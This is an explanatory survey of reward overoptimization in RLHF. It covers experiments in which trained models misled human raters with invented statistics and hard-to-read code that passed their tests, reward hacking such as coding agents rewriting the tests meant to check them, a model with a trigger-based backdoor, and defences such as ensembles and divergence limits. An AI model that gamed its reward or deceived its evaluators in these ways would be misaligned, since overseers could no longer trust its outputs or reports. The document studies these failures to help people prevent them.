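Many users noticed the GPT-4o problem within days, but a policy that learns to hide its mistakes would be harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such a policy, without prompting models to deceive or rewarding them for it.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments. Then 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

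In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other.

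| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed does not explain the rise.

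The trained models invented more plausible statistics and kept their arguments consistent, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models' wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. Those programs often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58 percent, yet the rater accepted only the trained model's program.

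When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment. It shows that the problem can arise under fairly ordinary conditions, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for other models and raters.

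### Help for raters

Giving raters more time when collecting training judgments was not enough to solve the problem. One of the question-answering rewards came from people who had judged without a deadline, but the policy trained on it still misled raters who had three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test whether raters without a deadline would have caught the trained policy's errors. People can answer these questions under better conditions, since groups of three to five working without a time limit produced the benchmark's answer key.

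The programmers made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs than the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Running the code helped little because the trained model had learned to pass the simple tests that people tend to write.

Some developers, including NVIDIA, hire experts and let them search the web. This is a sensible response to the trouble that difficult misconceptions gave crowd workers, who had neither advantage. But it is not clear from this how many errors experts prevent. Wen and colleagues studied raters who were already competent at the tasks, and list the effect of using more or less capable raters as an open question.

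To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that responses that agree with a user who needs correcting aren't preferred too often. Community Alignment's results make this plausible, but the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced data.

Another idea is to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had done this almost perfectly with a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, whose errors had emerged from ordinary training, and it did little better than guessing.

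AI assistance could let raters check things they can't check alone. An assistant might split a task into smaller parts, write harder tests, criticize an answer, or argue against another assistant in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Such tests matter because criticism of an answer can mislead a rater too.

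## How the score and true quality come apart

A reward model adds its own errors to the raters' errors because it scores many responses that nobody has compared. Training favors responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrated it.

Researchers call the score that training optimizes the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for what people want. To measure the proxy's error, they compare it with a *gold reward*, usually a larger reward model whose scores they define as correct. *Overoptimization* means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall.

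The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Reinforcement learning researchers call such failures reward hacking.

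### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

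Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

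In these safe cases, the proxy is unhackable only because the robot never acts at random. Suppose the proxy ignores the kitchen, and one policy always cleans the attic while another cleans both the bedroom and kitchen 80 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first policy has the higher proxy value, 1 against 0.8, but the second has the higher true value, 1.6 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all of them. For a single prompt, the only useful unhackable proxies are the true reward multiplied by a positive number, with or without a constant added. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help. The result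 applies to language models because they sample tokens from probabilities that training can adjust slightly.

A finite list of policies is different, since it leaves gaps in which a proxy can disagree with the true reward harmlessly. Skalse and colleagues state in a theorem that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies, plotted by how often they take each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. On a line, any reward function can only rank them forwards, backwards or all equal, so no proxy can differ from the true reward harmlessly and still be useful.

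The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would still count. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking but doesn't estimate how much damage to expect. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

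*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition that compares the trained policy with a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, so that it is reasonable to optimize. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. In one example, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator hack their reward if traffic is worse than it would be with ordinary human drivers. A language model that improves and then loses half of its improvement has overoptimized, but it has not hacked its reward in this sense because it is still better than the starting policy.

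### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgments, because quality has to be checked at every stage of training and the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold model's score along the way.

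Because the labels in this experiment contain no careless clicks or differences of opinion, any gap between the proxy and gold rewards comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

Whether the researchers optimized by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had fallen to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold model's scores for riddles may be unreliable, so the researchers averaged over many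 prompts.

The averages followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Doubling a small change to a policy roughly quadruples its divergence, so the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gain in gold reward is then:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly the gains run out.

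Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the starting point, so it can't be right very close to that point, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

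### Where the gain peaks

At the peak, moving slightly further neither raises nor lowers the gold reward, so the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives:

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so:

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

The table uses made-up constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

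| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | – | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | – | 1.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At d = 3.5, which takes more than half a million responses, the gain has dropped to 1.05. Under the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, while reinforcement learning loses it at e (about 2.7) times its own peak distance, so the decline after the peak is gentler with reinforcement learning.

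The made-up constants follow the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. This is partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, and those changes still add to the divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows less optimization with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

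### What changes the curve

With 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size of proxy. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak for one size of proxy from the results for others.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, where random guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

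The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, at least across the two sizes tested. With 6 billion parameters, it started with better responses than the smaller policy and so gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their runs. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but no higher gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping by limiting that distance. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than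 the explicit penalty.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much fresh comparisons would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain for d/k, which exceeds the gain from a single stage by βd log k. With the constants in the table, four stages would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

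### Noise slows the gain but doesn't reverse it

It is tempting to explain the decline by saying that reward models are noisy, but ordinary noise can't produce it. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a high score is then probably somewhat good and somewhat lucky. On average, the share of its lead that is real is

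variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

If true quality and the error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better than average. If the error has three times the variance, the response is 1 point better. More noise slows improvement, but a higher score still means a better response on average, so the gold reward never starts to fall.

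The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β), where β is now the penalty's coefficient. If the score is quality plus error, this factor splits into e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). The first part favours better responses, and the second doesn't change average quality if error is unrelated to quality. Weakening the penalty can then only raise average quality.

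For quality to fall, the reward model must make its largest errors on bad responses. Suppose half of the reference model's bear stories are dull (quality 0) and nearly all the others are good (quality 1). The reward model scores these stories correctly. But one story in a thousand is a string of charming adjectives with no plot. Its quality is −1, and the reward model scores it 2.

| KL penalty coefficient β | Share of plotless stories | Average score | Average quality |
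|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

Training first replaces dull stories with good ones, which raises both the average score and the average quality. Once the penalty is weak enough, training replaces good stories with plotless ones, and the score keeps rising while quality collapses. The reward model is right 99.9 percent of the time on the reference model's own stories, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem.

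Gao and colleagues believe that most of the decline in their experiment came from errors of this kind, on responses unlike those in the training data. This is called *extremal Goodhart*. For example, a preference for length may be harmless on the training data but harmful once the policy writes answers far longer than any in it.

A policy might also deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists more active forms of exploitation in newer systems, such as coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

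### Rare but enormous errors

The argument about independent noise assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they aren't. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while height is light-tailed.

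If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as it likes to the reference model. The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and make responses that score above t appear with probability c/t, leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Since each of those responses adds at least t, they raise the average by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

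(c/t) × log(1 / chance that the reference model scores above t)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and we want to raise the average score by 10. With a threshold of 100, a tenth of the policy's responses must exceed it, which requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about 1.1 nats. With a threshold of 1,000, one response in a hundred must exceed it, and the divergence falls to 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the figures are one in 100,000 and 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 nats however high the threshold.

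Such a policy writes almost exactly what the reference model writes, except for an occasional response with an extremely high score. Its average score can be enormous while its average quality is no better than the reference model's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The KL penalty doesn't rule out this policy, because its divergence from the reference model is close to zero. They don't claim that training would necessarily find it.

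Selecting responses by score has the same weakness. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. An extremely high score then almost always results from one huge error, so as a developer raises the cutoff for accepting a response, the average quality of accepted responses returns to what it was without selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

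The researchers then examined the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked close to normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also used an optimization method to search for texts with extreme scores. If a policy wrote the best text they found 1 percent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy.

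These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but light-tailed errors that are independent of quality don't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, as in the example of the plotless stories. They also show that quality can decline even if errors average zero at every level of quality. If only middling responses get unpredictable scores, strict selection ends up choosing middling responses that scored high by luck. Alternatively, a better search might find heavy tails in these models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones.

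### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but the effect on α and β was less regular than that of model size, and they gave no formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model trains on M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

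√(min(log M, K))

The gain depends on having both enough comparisons and enough room for the policy to move. Loosening the limit on divergence is useless or harmful when there are few comparisons, and more comparisons don't help when that limit is tight.

The proof uses a simplified setting where each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The policy sees the results of M comparisons and then chooses a relevant response. The proof uses two separate arguments to bound the policy's gain.

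The limit from divergence rests on a standard inequality. For any positive number t, it says that

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The K/t term reflects what the policy can gain by moving K nats from the reference model, and the other term reflects the spread of rewards under that model. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). This square root matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to d.

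The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give the policy no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the best of those 2pM responses, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The gain therefore can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

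A policy can come close to these limits by using a ranking of about √(2M) responses, made by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. As M and K grow, its gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows the same way when comparisons are noisy, because a response's share of wins becomes a reliable guide to its rank.

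In this ideal case, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy and gold rewards are equal for every policy. Extra optimization therefore never lowers the average gold reward, and the gain levels off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' formula thus describes the height of the peak. The fall after the peak happens because real reward models use their data less well than the ideal proxy does.

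To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. They also tried *tilting*, which reweights the same responses according to the formula for the optimal policy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that a curve explains, for four of the ten settings. They drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

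| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Consistent | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Consistent | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or its square root. They separate √(log M) from log M much less clearly, since the two have almost the same shape over this range. With the smallest proxy, both fitted about equally well. With consistent labels and the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better, though the difference in R² was small.

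Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises √(log M) from 3.55 to 3.65, an increase of less than 3 percent. Doubling √(log M) from 3.55 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. These figures apply to more data of the same kind, collected without knowing where the current reward model goes wrong. Comparisons that target its mistakes could help more, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work.

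The experiment has other limits. An AI model supplied all the judgments. The researchers trained no policies. Both methods only choose among or reweight responses that the reference model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from that model. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons per prompt. Gold rewards within a prompt weren't quite normally distributed, although the formula still fitted well.

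### The same decline without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

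Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the constraint was weak, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, whose loss penalizes gaps that grow too wide, was less prone to this decline and showed little or none with the largest model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a formula of the best-of-n type, so the result doesn't show which is right.

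The usual warning signs did little to predict the decline. With DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implied scores ranked held-out pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate. Correcting for length improved some results but did not stop the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to DPO's loss, which depends only on relative probabilities and so lets the policy favour responses that nobody has compared. Suppose the reference model finds responses A and B equally likely, and two raters disagree about which is better. A policy that writes each half the time has the same loss as one that gives both the same tiny probability and nearly always writes a third response, C. With ordinary RLHF, a reward model that misjudges C does no harm until the policy produces C and gets a high score for it. With DPO, the policy and the implied reward are the same model, so an error in one is immediately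 an error in the other. When they trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### Evidence from human comparisons

All these experiments used an AI model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of overoptimization, the difference between what raters choose and what people want. The policies that learned to persuade raters of wrong answers would look like successes in an experiment that treated raters' approval as the gold reward.

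Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used human comparisons to measure the part of the gap between score and true quality that comes from the reward model. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and checked the results with the other. Both scores should rise if a policy's responses are improving, but the second model's score should lag if the policy is exploiting peculiarities of the first. The scores agreed early in training but later diverged, so overoptimization also occurs with human data.

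This was not visible from the optimized score alone, which rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues saw a similar, nearly straight rise in their proxy rewards while the gold reward was falling. In both cases, a developer watching only the training score would see steady progress.

A second reward model can catch only errors that the first doesn't share. Both halves of the data came from the same raters, so neither this check nor a test on held-out comparisons can reveal the raters' own mistakes.

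## Limiting the exploitation of reward models

Developers can use a group of reward models, called an ensemble, during training instead of saving a second model to check the result. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will probably get ordinary scores from the others.

### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models. The first takes their mean. The second takes the lowest, so a response does well only if every model scores it highly. The third takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses whose scores vary more between models.

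They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons, but with different random starting values in the output layer and a different data order. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final result by about 30 percent over a single reward model, or about 75 percent with the noisy labels. The gold reward declined under the mean when labels were noisy, but never under the lowest-score and variance rules. With PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 then prevented the decline without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably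 limited the gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The comparisons left much of each model's behaviour undetermined, and pretraining influenced how it scored unfamiliar responses.

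An ensemble is therefore more diverse if its members are pretrained separately, but Coste and colleagues used members with the same pretraining. In one summarization test, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the supervised fine-tuned model 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90 percent. Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for this purpose, and even an ensemble with shared pretraining has to run every member on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model to avoid this extra computation.

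Taking the lowest score also requires the members to share a scale. Comparisons can't determine a reward model's offset for each prompt, so one member might score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. Its score would then always be the lowest, so the ensemble would behave like that one model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

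### Errors that every member shares

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic | −1 | 9.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.3 | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| Padded list | 0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

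If only the first two answers are available, the mean selects the off-topic one, because Model 1's error is large enough to outweigh the other two scores. Both cautious rules select the clear answer. But all three rules select the padded list when it is available. The models overrate it by the same amount, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error, and adding a fourth model with the same error wouldn't help.

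Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of this. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were in a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In summarization, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries and of the passages it copied. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

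The researchers argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases similar to the training data but underestimate it far from that data. Policy training moves responses away from the training data, where every reward model in the ensemble may err in the same direction.

### Pessimistic scoring

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. It assumes that the reward model gives a range of possible scores for a response, such as the scores of an ensemble's members:

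pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula can be derived by imagining an opponent who shifts probability towards the lower scores, with a penalty of β added to the average score for every nat by which the new distribution diverges from the original. The formula gives the lowest total the opponent can reach. For the off-topic answer, with scores of 9, −1 and −1, it gives 2.2 at β = 100, 1.4 at β = 10 and −0.6 at β = 1. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β nears zero.

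If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The last column of the table shows the result for β = 1. The off-topic answer gets −8.8, far below any member's score, because three such uneven scores don't resemble a normal distribution. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is about 71 percent of the variance.

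Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify a pessimistic score. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula that averages over the possible rewards instead of guarding against the worst of them, and in that formula uncertainty raises the score. A developer chooses the pessimistic version because policy training favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Pessimism helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong, and that depends on which responses the comparisons cover. Suppose each comparison measures the quality of a style of answer with a random error of standard deviation 1, and the pessimistic score subtracts two standard errors. The penalty is 0.02 for a style with 10,000 comparisons, 0.2 for one with 100 and 1 for one with four. The policy will avoid the rarely compared style unless its estimated quality is much higher, even if people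 would prefer it.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for a pessimistic method. The guarantee bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any chosen target policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square of a coefficient that measures how poorly the comparisons cover the target's responses. When the term containing this coefficient dominates, doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the bound, and offsetting that increase takes about sixteen times as many comparisons.

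Developers can also make the reward model pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the reward model first trains on comparisons as usual. It then trains to give the policy's responses low scores while the policy trains to get high ones. This is meant to let developers optimize the policy against the reward model without a KL penalty.

### Stopping early and staying close

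A developer can limit how hard the policy optimizes the score instead of changing the score itself. The simplest way is to stop training early, but the optimized score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. In Anthropic's experiment with two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, which suggests a stopping point.

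Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. The best limit on divergence from the reference model depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. But this divergence is an imperfect measure of risk. Reward models make their worst errors on responses unlike those in the comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the comparisons often come from a different model. A response can therefore be typical of the reference model and still be unlike those in the comparisons. A KL limit also restricts changes that the developer has good reason to trust.

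KL divergence is also lenient about rare responses. Compare two changes to a policy:

- A common response goes from 50 to 90 percent of the output.
- A strange response goes from 0.1 to 10 percent.

Both changes amount to 0.37 nats. Raters have probably seen the response in the first case many times, but the second change makes a response 100 times more common even though the reward model may have learned almost nothing about it.

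In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose limiting the *chi-squared divergence* instead. It is the average of the probability ratio over the policy's outputs, minus one, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. The first change has a chi-squared divergence of 0.64 and the second 9.8. The two divergences differ even more for the policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which reach enormous scores with almost no KL divergence. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 lowers the KL divergence but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 10,000 to about 100,000.

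The researchers prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference model. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the true gain from the first change is at least 0.40. For the second change, the bound is −1.35, which doesn't rule out serious harm. To use the bound, a developer has to estimate r, which requires an independent measure of true quality.

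Their RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and ran each method five times:

| Limit | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| No training (reference model) | 16.37 | – |
| No limit | 9.16 | 0.80 |

Having a limit mattered far more than the choice of limit. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was within the variation between runs, although chi-squared gave more consistent results. The researchers reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't observe during training.

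The choice of limit matters more when actions have lasting consequences. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can change each dose only slightly and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting how much the doses changed did not improve on the starting policy, while limiting which glucose levels the patient reached reduced the loss by about a third. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

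### Fresh comparisons

Limiting optimization does not correct the reward model's errors. To correct them, developers can ask raters to compare responses from the current policy, which are the most likely to exploit those errors.

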